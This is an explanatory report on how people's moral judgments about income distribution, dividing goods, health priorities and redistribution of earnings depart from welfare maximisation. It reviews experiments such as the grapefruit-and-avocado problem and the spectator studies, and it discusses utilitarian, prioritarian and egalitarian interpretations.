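# Where moral judgment departs from maximising welfare: income, health care and punishment

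## What utilitarianism recommends in the three domains, and what counts as a departure

Utilitarianism is the view that the right option is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed its classical form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and economists and officials still use it when they compare policies by adding up gains and losses. Psychologists later began to study whether people unfamiliar with the theory make moral judgments that agree with it.

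People's moral judgments often depart from maximising welfare. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, pointed to three areas that otherwise have little in common. In health care, most people will not accept a lower cure rate for one group of patients in exchange for a higher rate in a larger group. When they judge incomes, most give some weight to equality and do not simply pick the highest total. They also prefer retributive punishment to deterrent punishment, even though deterrent penalties would leave less crime. Sheskin and Baumard suggest that moral judgment is non-utilitarian in general.

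In this report, a departure is a judgment that rejects, or declines to require, the option with the greatest total welfare. The term does not imply that the judgment is mistaken. Whether departures about income, health care and punishment have a common source is an open question. People may apply a single idea of fairness in all three domains, or they may apply different habits of thought that look alike only because each departs from maximising welfare.

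### What a utilitarian would choose

A utilitarian has reasons both for and against redistributing income. One reason for it is declining marginal utility, which means that an extra unit of money or goods adds less well-being the more a person already has. In *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, the psychologist Baron (1993) explains this by what people buy. Poor people spend on food and shelter, while rich people already have those and spend extra money on things that satisfy their goals less efficiently. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar does five times as much good for a person on $20,000 as for a person on $100,000, and moving it from the richer to the poorer raises total well-being.

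Incentives are a reason for some inequality. People work and train partly because they expect to keep some of what they earn, and if taxes left everyone with the same income, many would produce less. The best distribution lies somewhere between "to each the same" and "to each according to her contribution", which Baron regards as crude approximations. He thinks that only research on both effects can locate it. The philosopher Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, adds envy and hatred to the harms of inequality. Baron notes that people in poor health or with little schooling cannot respond much to incentives, which gives a utilitarian an extra reason to equalise health care and education.

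The calculation is simpler, in principle, for a health service with a fixed budget. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by health quality from 0 for death to 1 for full health, so ten years at 0.7 make seven QALYs. Cost-effectiveness is the health gained per unit of money spent. Suppose a planner has $1 million and must choose between two treatments for different diseases. One costs $10,000 per patient and adds two QALYs, so the budget treats 100 people and yields 200 QALYs. The other costs $50,000 per patient and adds five QALYs, so the budget treats 20 people and yields 100 QALYs. A planner who wants the most health buys the cheaper treatment, even though each patient who goes without the expensive one loses five QALYs and each patient treated gains only two.

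Utilitarians care about well-being, however, and QALYs measure only health. Someone who favours the severely ill because severe illness also exhausts families and frightens neighbours disagrees with the planner about how to measure benefit, but may be just as utilitarian.

Punishment harms the offender, so by Baron's rule it needs compensating gains. The main one is deterrence, the prevention of future offences through the threat or example of punishment. A utilitarian judge therefore harms offenders only as much as the future benefits justify, and does not impose suffering that helps nobody, however terrible the crime. A utilitarian can still favour heavy sentences, for instance where offenders are hard to catch, and sentences that rise with the gravity of the crime. Bentham drew up thirteen rules of proportion between crimes and punishments, two of which forbid excess (McHugh 2008, *Utilitarianism,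 Punishment, and Ideal Proportionality in Penal Law*). Someone who believes in proportion therefore does not necessarily believe in just deserts, the principle that punishment should be proportionate to the moral wrong committed.

This makes departures hard to identify. Someone who picks an equal division may think that the poor gain more than the rich lose, and someone who lets high earners keep their money may be thinking about how hard those earners will work next year. The economist Schokkaert, in *Mr. Fairmind Is Post-Welfarist*, reports wide agreement in Western societies that effort deserves reward, but he doubts that this is purely an opinion about justice, because people may be reasoning about incentives without knowing it. Sheskin and Baumard's income example has a related weakness, because it sets equality against total income, and the distribution with the highest total income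 may not have the highest total welfare.

### Twelve grapefruits and twelve avocados

To identify a departure, an experimenter has to specify how each option affects people's welfare and see whether respondents still reject the option with the highest total. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On dividing justly*, tried to do this by asking how to divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's body extracts 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, the more the better, and they cannot trade afterwards.

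The avocados should plainly go to Smith, so only the division of the grapefruits is in question. If Jones gets *g* of them, he has 100*g* milligrams and Smith has 600 + 50(12 − *g*), for a total of 1,200 + 50*g*. Jones loses 100 milligrams for every grapefruit that goes to Smith instead, while Smith gains only 50. The total is therefore largest when Jones gets all twelve, which gives him 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. They have equal amounts at *g* = 8, when each gets 800 milligrams and the total is 200 below the maximum of 1,800.

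Yaari and Bar-Hillel put this problem to 163 people and asked them to choose among five divisions. They gave another 122 people a version with the same fruit and figures, but with tastes in place of needs. In that version, Jones loves grapefruit and will buy any number at up to a dollar a pound, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will buy any number of either at up to fifty cents a pound. The two men are in the same tax bracket.

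| Jones gets | Smith gets | Units (Jones / Smith) | Total | Needs version | Tastes version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruits, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruits, 6 avocados | 600 / 600 | 1,200 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruits | 6 grapefruits, 12 avocados | 600 / 900 | 1,500 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruits | 4 grapefruits, 12 avocados | 800 / 800 | 1,600 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruits | 3 grapefruits, 12 avocados | 900 / 750 | 1,650 | 8% | 24% |
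| 12 grapefruits | 12 avocados | 1,200 / 600 | 1,800 | 2% | 35% |

Hardly anyone maximised welfare when the choice involved needs, but about a third did when it involved tastes, making it the most common answer in that case.

Responses to the needs and tastes versions diverged further when Smith was made less efficient. When he drew only 20 milligrams from each fruit, an equal division gave each man 400 milligrams, 640 short of the possible total of 1,440, and 82% of a new group chose it. In the tastes version, the same change, from fifty cents to twenty, cut the share choosing the equalising division from 28% to 6% and raised the share of maximisers to 47%. Bar-Hillel (1992) concludes in *Judgments of Distributive Justice* that people give more to the less efficient user when they are meeting needs, and more to the more efficient user when they are handing out pleasure. Support for compensating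 a poor metabolism was limited, however. When Smith drew only 9.1 milligrams per fruit, just 38% of 52 respondents chose equality, which would leave each man with about 200 milligrams when they could have had about 1,300 between them.

Schokkaert points out that a welfarist, someone who judges a distribution only by the levels of welfare in it, has to divide the fruit the same way in both versions, because the figures are the same. Most respondents seem to have cared where the welfare came from.

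Another variant suggests that respondents cared about the fruit as well. Yaari and Bar-Hillel rewrote the needs problem so that Jones could use both fruits and Smith only avocados, with figures that kept the same pairs of outcomes possible. This time 38% of 110 respondents picked the maximising division, 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, compared with 2% before. Yaari and Bar-Hillel don't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that only Jones could use the grapefruits, and the maximising division gave each man six avocados, the only fruit they competed for.

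Most of the respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who had five minutes to answer a single problem at the end of their entrance examination. The exam setting may have encouraged them to look for a neat numerical answer, such as 800 each, but lecture audiences and economists in Israel and the United States gave similar answers. Using invented people like Jones and Smith doesn't seem to matter much either. Hufe and Weishaar, in *Just Cheap Talk?*, compared a hypothetical fairness survey with choices that could set a real person's monthly earnings, and got nearly identical results.

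People outside Jerusalem also give weight to need. In *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, Bauer and Romann had 400 people in Germany divide 1,000 logs between two villagers who had chopped 500 each, one of whom needed a warmer room because of a metabolic disease. On average, respondents gave the needier villager 58 or 59% of the wood. A utilitarian could endorse this if the wood does more good for that villager. But respondents gave the villager less when the disease came from smoking against a doctor's advice than when it was present from birth. The smoker needs the warmth just as much, so a utilitarian has no reason to treat the two cases differently unless giving smokers less wood discourages smoking.

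### How much well-being is in a milligram?

Baron objects that the grapefruit problem specifies the amount of vitamin but not how much good it does. If each milligram adds the same amount of well-being, Jones should have all the grapefruits. If each man needs 800 milligrams to stay alive, a utilitarian will insist on 800 each. If the benefit tails off gradually and in the same way for both, the best division lies somewhere between. Envy could also favour a more equal division. People who choose 800 each may therefore be maximising welfare on their own assumptions, and Baron concludes that experiments of this sort cannot show whether anti-utilitarian biases exist.

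Yaari and Bar-Hillel recognised part of the difficulty. In a footnote, they assume that the amounts vary too little for any decline in the vitamin's effect to matter, but nothing in the question conveyed this assumption to the respondents.

The force of this objection depends on how quickly the value of a further milligram falls as a person gets more. In the usual textbook form of declining marginal utility, that value is inversely proportional to the amount the person already has. When Jones has 1,200 milligrams and Smith has 600, Jones values another milligram half as much as Smith does, but he gets twice as many from a grapefruit. These effects cancel, so giving Jones every grapefruit is still the best division. If the value is instead inversely proportional to the square of the amount, the best division gives him about ten. Exact equality is best only if the value of a milligram drops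 by at least half right at 800 milligrams, as it does with Baron's survival minimum.

A minimum of 800 cannot explain the next result, in which Smith extracts 20 milligrams and 82% gave each man 400, because both men would then die. To explain both results without a preference for equality, we would have to suppose either that each group assumed a different minimum, which happened to match the equal split, or that everyone assumed the value of the vitamin declines extremely steeply. Both are possible, but it seems more likely that most respondents wanted equal amounts for their own sake. The needs result is therefore decent evidence of a departure, though Baron is right that it is not proof.

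His objection is stronger against the comparison with tastes. A man who will buy any number of grapefruits at up to a dollar a pound values the tenth as highly as the first, at least in money. The tastes version therefore ruled out a decline in value that the needs version left possible. A consistent utilitarian who believed that the body can use only so much vitamin could answer the two questions differently, and so could Schokkaert's welfarist.

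### Forbidden, optional, or against a good rule

A respondent might accept that every milligram does equal good and still give each man 800 milligrams. She might think it would be wrong to give Jones all the grapefruits, or only that nobody has to and either division is acceptable. Both views depart from utilitarianism, which makes the option with the greatest total obligatory, but a questionnaire can easily fail to distinguish them. Sheskin and Baumard noticed that earlier researchers had mostly asked whether maximising was acceptable. In their own trolley study, 70% thought it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but only 36% thought it required. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked for the most just division, so their respondents' answers show which division they ranked first but not whether they would forbid their second choice.

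She might also hold a different view, that people should follow a general rule of equal shares even in the occasional case where it fails to maximise welfare. A utilitarian can hold this view too. Baron gives the example of a teacher whose students ask for extra time on an assignment. Some deserve it, but the teacher will misjudge which, and may do better over the years by refusing every request than by judging each one.

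Hare built a theory on this idea, now known as two-level utilitarianism. At the critical level, a person with full information and plenty of time works out which act in a particular case would do the most good. Hardly anyone is in that position. Ordinary people are short of time and facts and prone to deceive themselves in their own favour, so in daily life they need fairly simple principles, learned in childhood. Critical thinking is used to select the principles that, if generally accepted, would bring conduct closest to what a perfectly informed utilitarian would choose. Hare insists that these principles are more than rules of thumb, because a well-brought-up person feels repugnance at breaking one and indignation when others do.

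Principles are selected for the good that comes from people accepting them, which can differ from the good that would come from people following them perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates the difference with adultery. A principle that allowed adultery when a marriage was already breaking up might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it honestly. But the ban does better once would-be adulterers start persuading themselves that their marriages are over.

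So a person who refuses to maximise may be showing the character that a utilitarian educator hoped to produce. The refusal is still a departure, since it turns down the better option in the case at hand, but it no longer counts against utilitarianism as an account of what makes acts right. Hare also argues that it is illegitimate to test his theory against intuitions about fantastic cases, because people did not acquire their principles to deal with them. He could dismiss the grapefruit result on that ground, since choices about vitamin F are not an everyday problem. Health ministries and sentencing commissions, however, decide the same kinds of case repeatedly, and they have staff, data and time to think. If they also decline to maximise, a utilitarian will find it hard to blame haste or ignorance.

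Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie also doubted that one person can think at both levels. They objected that someone who really feels a principle's force sees the situation in its terms, and cannot at the same time regard the principle as a device for producing good results. Hare answered that a commander in battle keeps the details of tactics, the aim of victory and the maxims of his training in mind together. Whoever is right, Hare's theory makes survey answers harder to interpret. On his account people hold their everyday principles with full conviction, so a respondent might call the maximising option simply wrong either because she rejects utilitarianism or because she had a utilitarian upbringing. An experimenter can try to separate the two explanations by stipulating that following the principle will do no good this time, now or later, but this works only if the respondent believes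 it.

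## Choosing between a higher total income and a more equal one

Disputes about income often compare a society that has more money in total with one that shares its money more evenly. People who know their own position in a society find it hard to make this choice impartially. The economist John Harsanyi, in the 1950s, and the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), therefore imagined people choosing how to distribute income without knowing which position they would occupy. Harsanyi argued that they would pick the society with the highest average utility, as a utilitarian would for a population of fixed size. Rawls argued for the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, and so selects the distribution in which the worst-off do best.

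### Students who did not know their own income

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's prediction on real people. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports 98 such experiments with students in the United States, Canada and Poland. In groups of five, the students read about four rules for distributing income. The rules were to raise the lowest income as far as possible, to maximise the average income, to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and to maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest.

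The students had to pass a test on the rules. In most versions they then practised on tables like the one below. They drew slips that assigned them an income class, and were paid a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed the rules, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If all five agreed on a rule, the experimenters used it to select the group's income distribution, and in most versions assigned each student an income from it at random. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

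| Distribution | Lowest class | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest class | Average, if the classes are equal in size | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
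| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 | Highest floor |

Of the 81 groups that settled on a rule, 63 (78%) chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, or floor. Ten maximised the average with no floor, and only one adopted Rawls's rule. Nationality made little difference, although Poland then had a communist government. In the version that the experimenters ran in both North America and Poland, all 14 North American groups and 9 of 12 Polish groups chose a floor. Students worried about people going hungry and also about removing the incentive to work. One wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

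This result counts against Rawls, but it is weaker evidence about Harsanyi. He wrote about average utility, which the students' booklet replaced with average income. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the textbook form of declining marginal utility, then distribution 3 produces the most well-being of the four. A floor of $13,000 or $14,000 selects the same distribution, so a group that rejected "maximise the average" in favour of such a floor may have been agreeing with Harsanyi.

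Most North American groups set their floors lower still, at around $11,000 on average. That would exclude none of the four distributions, so on this table they would have ended up with distribution 1 and been less egalitarian than a textbook utilitarian. Their floor changed the outcome only where the lowest class would otherwise have been in real poverty. In one practice example, the lowest class received $6,000 when the average was maximised, $10,000 when a floor was set at that amount, and $13,000 under Rawls's rule. The Polish groups set higher floors, averaging $19,733.

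The students also had their own money at stake. Someone who votes for a floor may want to protect the poor, or may dislike the chance of leaving with almost nothing. Harsanyi's approach cannot separate these motives because, as *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* explains, it derives a person's attitude to inequality from her attitude to risk. The groups behaved much as Hare would have expected. He thought Rawls had confused his own rule with insurance. A sensible person pays to rule out a calamity such as losing her house in a fire, but she does not give up every other gain to make the worst outcome slightly better.

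### Advising a society from outside

In *Judgments of Social Justice*, Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues (1993) asked people to rank income distributions as advisers to a hypothetical society, so their own incomes were not at stake. The study varied how much income in that society depended on merit. When income depended mostly on luck and other factors outside people's control, participants tended to prefer a more equal distribution to a larger total. Many rankings also seemed to fit Rawls's rule of making the lowest income as high as possible. *Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach, Scott and colleagues, 2003) questions that last finding because the earlier study measured inequality by the gap in dollars, which may not distinguish people who want to raise the lowest income from people who want equality.

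Michelbach and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They had 667 undergraduates in Houston rate nine income distributions on a scale from 0 to 10, again as outside advisers. Average income was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth. Each student read that effort and ability explained 10%, 50% or 90% of income in the society.

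In four comparisons between a richer society and a more equal one, students rated the more equal society about 1.3 points higher on average. But they disagreed widely. Their combined scores ranged from −26 to +30, on a scale from −30 (extreme preference for the larger total) to +30 (extreme preference for equality).

Michelbach and colleagues could match 76% of the students to one of several strategies. Of those students, 18%, or about one in seven of all students, followed Rawls's rule, accepting more inequality when the poorest fifth gained from it and rejecting it when the poorest fifth lost.

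This result is compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's finding of only one Rawlsian group in 81. Their groups of five had to be unanimous, and if one student in seven is a Rawlsian, a group will rarely consist of five Rawlsians. The groups' choices therefore understate how many individuals hold minority views.

The strongest egalitarians, 15% of the students with an identifiable strategy, are a better candidate for a departure from utilitarianism. They rated a society averaging $32,000 at least as highly as a slightly less equal one averaging $42,000, even though the poorest fifth had more in the richer society. Declining marginal utility cannot justify that, because it makes money less valuable to the rich without making it harmful to anyone. A utilitarian would have to appeal to envy or social conflict. Few people seem to go this far. When Michelbach and colleagues added two more comparisons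 to the definition, the share fell to 6%. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* also reports experiments in which people attended more to the lowest payoff than to the spread of payoffs.

Students' responses to information about merit are also hard for a utilitarian to explain. White students cared less about equality when effort and ability explained more of income, and their combined scores fell by about three points with each step from 10% to 50% to 90%. If they took the figures at face value, they could not have been allowing for lost incentives, because each distribution already stated the society's income. For a utilitarian, the same incomes should do the same good whether people earned them by effort or luck. Minority students' preferences did not change with this information. Michelbach and colleagues suggest that these students distrusted claims that income reflects merit,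 since they also gave lower estimates of how far this is true in the United States.

How strongly people prefer equality depends heavily on how researchers ask. Economists often summarise this preference with a number, *α*, where the value of an extra dollar to a person with income *y* is proportional to *y* to the power of −*α*. If *α* is 0, only total income matters. If *α* is 1, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. As *α* rises without limit, the rule approaches Rawls's, which maximises the income of the worst-off.

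Layard and Oparina (2026) report in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that estimates of *α* are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers from a richer person to a poorer one. When people compare whole societies, estimates range from 1 to over 3. Declining marginal utility alone could explain many of these values, so we can rarely tell from someone's preferences about income whether they are maximising well-being.

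### Distributions of well-being

In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) asked participants to judge how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. Participants were less sensitive to changes at the high end, as a utilitarian would expect. They also rated how good each outcome would be for the person who received it, and these utility ratings showed declining marginal utility too. A further task described the distributions by utility ratings instead of dollars or years.

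The ratings already allow for the fact that an extra dollar or year does less good to someone who has plenty, so a utilitarian should just add them up. Participants instead gave less weight to differences at the top of the utility scale, to an equivalent degree, as if utility itself had declining marginal utility.

An invented example shows why this is a departure from maximising welfare. Suppose a person's well-being equals the square root of her income in dollars. Societies A and B have two members each. In A, one is poor and the other rich, while in B both have the same income.

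| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | $10,000 and $160,000 | $57,600 and $57,600 |
| Total income | $170,000 | $115,200 |
| Well-being (square root of income) | 100 and 400 | 240 and 240 |
| Total well-being | 500 | 480 |
| Square root of well-being | 10 and 20 | 15.5 and 15.5 |
| Total after the second square root | 30 | 31 |

Society A has 48% more income than society B but only 4% more well-being, because most of its money goes to a rich man who benefits little from the last dollar. A utilitarian still prefers A because its total well-being is higher. Taking the square root a second time, now of each person's well-being, reverses the ranking. But someone who prefers B because the rich man gains little from his extra money has counted that fact twice, since the rich man's well-being score of 400 already reflects it.

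Greene and Baron think that participants made this mistake. "Extra amounts matter less to those who have plenty" is a good rule for money, food and most other goods, and people rarely have to apply it to anything else. When an experimenter gives them numbers for well-being, they apply it to those too. On this account, people depart from maximising welfare because they overgeneralise a rule that usually serves it. Greene and Baron suggest that the same mistake may lie behind a classic objection to utilitarianism, that it accepts unfair distributions for the sake of a larger total.

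### Is it a mistake?

Prioritarians, who hold that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is, would deny counting anything twice. They can accept that society A contains 20 more units of well-being and still prefer B. They use the first square root to measure how much each person benefits and the second to decide how much each benefit matters morally. In the example, one more unit of well-being for the person at 100 counts twice as much as one more for the person at 400.

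Giving priority to the worse off differs from valuing equality for its own sake. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* explains that egalitarians think it bad in itself that one person is worse off than another, while prioritarians look at how badly off each person is, whatever anyone else has. Someone holding either view could prefer a lower total in Greene and Baron's task without being confused.

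The main result fits both prioritarianism and an overgeneralised rule, because both predict that people will give less weight to well-being at the top of the scale. But they predict different relationships between judgments about money and judgments about well-being. A consistent prioritarian has two reasons to discount a rich person's extra dollars, since they produce less well-being and that well-being has less moral weight. Only the second reason applies to extra units of well-being, so she should discount money more steeply than utility ratings. Greene and Baron found an equivalent decline in both, as we would expect if people apply the same rule to any numbers they see. This evidence isn't conclusive, because participants who judged the money may not have been thinking of the utilities they assigned elsewhere.

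Greene and Baron also found that people avoided risk in gambles over utility, as they do in gambles over money. When only one person faces a gamble, nobody else is worse off with a stronger claim, so this too looks more like a general habit. A prioritarian could answer that a bad outcome deserves extra weight even when the alternative is a better outcome for the same person. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think this answer conflicts with common moral judgment. In one of their cases, a single patient might develop either a slight or a very severe impairment. In the other, one patient will develop the slight impairment and another the very severe one, and someone must choose which of them to help. People give more weight to the worse condition in the second case. Otsuka and Voorhoeve use this to argue for egalitarianism over prioritarianism, since only egalitarians care how one person fares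 compared with another.

Recent evidence also suggests that people's aversion to inequality is more than an aversion to risk. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) had 300 British adults choose between certain and uncertain outcomes that differed in life satisfaction, some for themselves and some for society. Most were averse to risk, but they were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. A habit of discounting high numbers should affect both equally, so some of the aversion to inequality seems to be about other people. The comparison is imperfect because the personal choices had a medical setting and some included a chance of death.

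People's preferences for equality can change with the wording. In *Biases in choices about fairness*, Michaelson (2015) surveyed 288 people in New York City parks about prizes for 100 school students. Of those who answered one version of the question, 78% preferred giving 34 students $2,400 each to giving 33 students $2,500 each. When Michaelson described the same prizes as the second stage of a game in which 66 students had already lost, 91% preferred the 34 equal prizes. Every student's prospects were the same in both versions, so neither a utilitarian nor a prioritarian has a reason to change her answer. The likely cause is that a single loser among 34 finalists stands out more than a 67th loser among 100 students.

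People were also less likely to choose equality when the stakes were smaller. Michaelson offered a choice between giving seven students $1,000 each in gift cards and giving all 100 students $70 each, and 61% chose the equal split. When he divided every amount by 100, only 36% did. Differences of a few dollars hardly affect anyone's marginal utility, so the two smaller options do about the same good. A utilitarian can therefore explain part of the drop, but not why most people preferred the unequal prizes when the amounts were small.

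Because the decline was equivalent for money and for utility, an overgeneralised rule is the more likely explanation for at least part of Greene and Baron's result. This does not refute prioritarianism, which someone can hold after thinking carefully about how money differs from well-being. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, likewise conclude that psychology cannot prove utilitarianism correct, although it can weaken intuitive arguments against it. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by showing participants a reversal like the one between societies A and B, explaining that the well-being figures already allow for the declining value of money, and asking whether they still prefer B. Participants who had made a mistake should change their minds, while prioritarians should not.

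### Can people rate well-being as instructed?

Both explanations assume that participants understood the utility scale. Baron's own objection to the grapefruit problem, that a milligram of vitamin is not a unit of well-being, also applies here. A person may read a rise from 20 to 30 on the scale as an escape from misery and a rise from 80 to 90 as barely noticeable. If she favours the first, she is maximising well-being as she understands it. Greene and Baron improved on the grapefruit problem by having participants rate the outcomes themselves, but a participant can rate outcomes in a sensible order without treating every step on the scale as an equal amount of good.

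Layard and Oparina faced the same difficulty in the closest recent counterpart to Greene and Baron's test. In August 2025, they surveyed 2,068 adults, a representative sample of the UK population, about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They asked how important it was to raise someone by one point from different starting levels, with the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median answers for the later steps were:

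| Step | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

A rise from 9 to 10 was therefore worth about half as much as a rise from 2 to 3. Layard and Oparina estimate an *α* of 0.48 for life satisfaction, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's well-being. The second square root in the invented example therefore roughly matches what the typical British respondent wanted. Respondents could not rate any step above 100, so those who thought the higher steps more important than the first could not say so. But this limit does not explain why the median fell steadily from 83 to 49.

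When Layard and Oparina asked respondents whether the question had made sense, 21% chose "not at all", the lowest of five answers, and only 27% chose "completely". Those who understood least showed no aversion to inequality (*α* was −0.10), while those who said that it made complete sense had an *α* of 0.61, so confusion about the task did not produce the preference for the worse off. But respondents who found the question clear could still have made the mistake that Greene and Baron describe, which is to apply a rule about money to life satisfaction without noticing.

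Layard and Oparina assume that the steps on the scale are equal and that scores are comparable between people. They cite evidence that people's answers are about equally consistent at every level when researchers ask them again. Cooper and colleagues object to this kind of inference. People may see the steps from 3 to 4 and from 8 to 9 as equally large without thinking that they add equal value to a life. If so, a preference for raising people from 3 to 4 might have nothing to do with fairness.

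Surveys about health have a similar problem. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (2026) sorted 440 people who gave valid answers by the point at which they switched from a programme that helps the better-off to one that helps the worse-off. Only six people simply maximised total health. That category was narrow, but adding the two neighbouring ones would have raised the count to just 26. More surprisingly, 144 people gave priority to those who were already healthier. Few people would defend that as a principle of justice, so some of the 144 had probably misunderstood the choice.

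The method also affects how strong the preference for the worse off appears. If a rise in life satisfaction from 2 to 4 counts as 100, Layard and Oparina's respondents valued a rise from 8 to 10 at a little over 50. By their calculations, Cooper and colleagues' gambles imply a value between about 2 and just under 13, depending on how one combines the answers. People in both surveys gave more weight to the worse off, but a government that used the lowest figure would treat gains among satisfied people as almost worthless.

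## Redistributing earnings that came from work or from luck

White students in Michelbach and colleagues' survey cared less about equality when they read that effort and ability explained more of people's income. But they were rating an imaginary society, and they may not have believed what they read about it. Economists can avoid both problems by asking people to divide real money between two workers who have just done a job. They call the person who divides the money a spectator, because she has no stake in the result. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example by James Konow from 2000, in which students in Los Angeles divided two workers' earnings largely in proportion to what each had produced.

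### Six dollars for one worker and nothing for the other

In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) used this method to compare the United States with Norway, where incomes are much more equal. They hired 1,334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and promised each $2 for taking part and a chance to earn more. The workers completed three short assignments before learning that the researchers would pay for each one. For each assignment, the researchers paired the workers and allotted $6 to one and nothing to the other. The workers learned how the researchers would choose who got the $6, but not who had got it. They also knew that a third person could change the division.

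The spectators were 1,000 adults in each country, largely representative in age, gender and region. Each made one decision about a real pair of workers, in one of three conditions. In the luck condition, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the merit condition, the more productive worker had got it. In both conditions, spectators could move any whole number of dollars from one worker to the other at no cost. The third condition also used a lottery, but the loser received only $1 for every $2 that the spectator took from the winner. The spectator could leave the winner and loser with $6 and $0, $4 and $1, $2 and $2, or $0 and $3.

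Almås and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that spectators chose. For two people, this is the difference between their payments divided by the total, so it is 0 if they get the same amount and 1 if one of them gets everything.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Average Gini, luck | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Average Gini, merit | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Average Gini, luck with costly redistribution | 0.37 | 0.22 |
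| Divided equally, luck | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Divided equally, merit | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Divided equally, luck with costly redistribution | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Egalitarians | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarians | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| None of these | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every condition, but people in both countries cared much more about whether earnings came from performance or luck than about the cost of redistribution. In the United States, the average Gini was 0.195 higher when earnings depended on performance than when they depended on luck, and only 0.011 higher when redistribution was costly. The corresponding differences in Norway were 0.155 and 0.049. The effect of cost was not statistically significant at the 5% level in either country.

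In this classification, egalitarians reject inequality whether it reflects performance or luck, meritocrats accept only inequality that reflects performance, and libertarians accept both. Each participant saw only one condition, so the researchers estimated the size of each group by comparing different people. They counted as egalitarians the share who divided the earnings equally in the merit condition, and as libertarians the share who let the lottery winner keep everything in the luck condition. They estimated the share of meritocrats as the share who gave more to the better performer in the merit condition minus the share who gave more to the winner in the luck condition. Some of the people counted as libertarians may have had no view about lotteries and been reluctant to interfere.

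### What a utilitarian would do with the money

The sums of money and the kinds of people are the same in the luck and merit conditions, so a utilitarian who considers only this one payment has no reason to treat them differently. Almås and colleagues add that, because of declining marginal utility, a utilitarian would equalise completely when redistribution loses no money and would otherwise weigh equality against the loss. They conclude that their participants were not utilitarians.

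The costly condition supports this conclusion better than the other two do, because the sums are so small. Suppose that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already has, and that each worker has $1,000. Total well-being is then highest when the product of the two workers' amounts is highest:

| Option | Product of the two amounts |
|---|---|
| Leave $6 and $0 | 1,006 × 1,000 = 1,006,000 |
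| Equalise for free, $3 and $3 | 1,003 × 1,003 = 1,006,009 |
| Equalise at a cost, $2 and $2 | 1,002 × 1,002 = 1,004,004 |

Equalising earnings is the better choice when it is free, but the gain is worth less than one cent to either worker, so a utilitarian could decide whether to equalise based on performance and lose almost nothing. When equalising costs money, it does as much harm as taking about $2 from one worker.

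The workers' exact wealth hardly matters. On the same assumption, leaving the $6 alone is best whenever each worker has more than $4 besides this payment. If they have less, the best option is $4 and $1. Yet most spectators in both countries chose $2 and $2. If the workers had more than $4 and every spectator had reasoned like this utilitarian, the average Gini in the costly condition would have been 1. The merit effect is good evidence that people care how income arose, but the costly condition shows more clearly that many would give up welfare for a division they consider fair.

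This interpretation assumes that spectators saw the cost as a real loss. The missing $2 presumably stayed in a research budget, and spectators who realised this might have thought it would do as much good there. Others may have considered the $6 in isolation, as if the workers owned nothing else, in which case sharing it is worth losing $2. The small stakes matter less for the comparison between luck and merit, given Hufe and Weishaar's results with monthly earnings. But people might be less willing to ignore a much larger waste.

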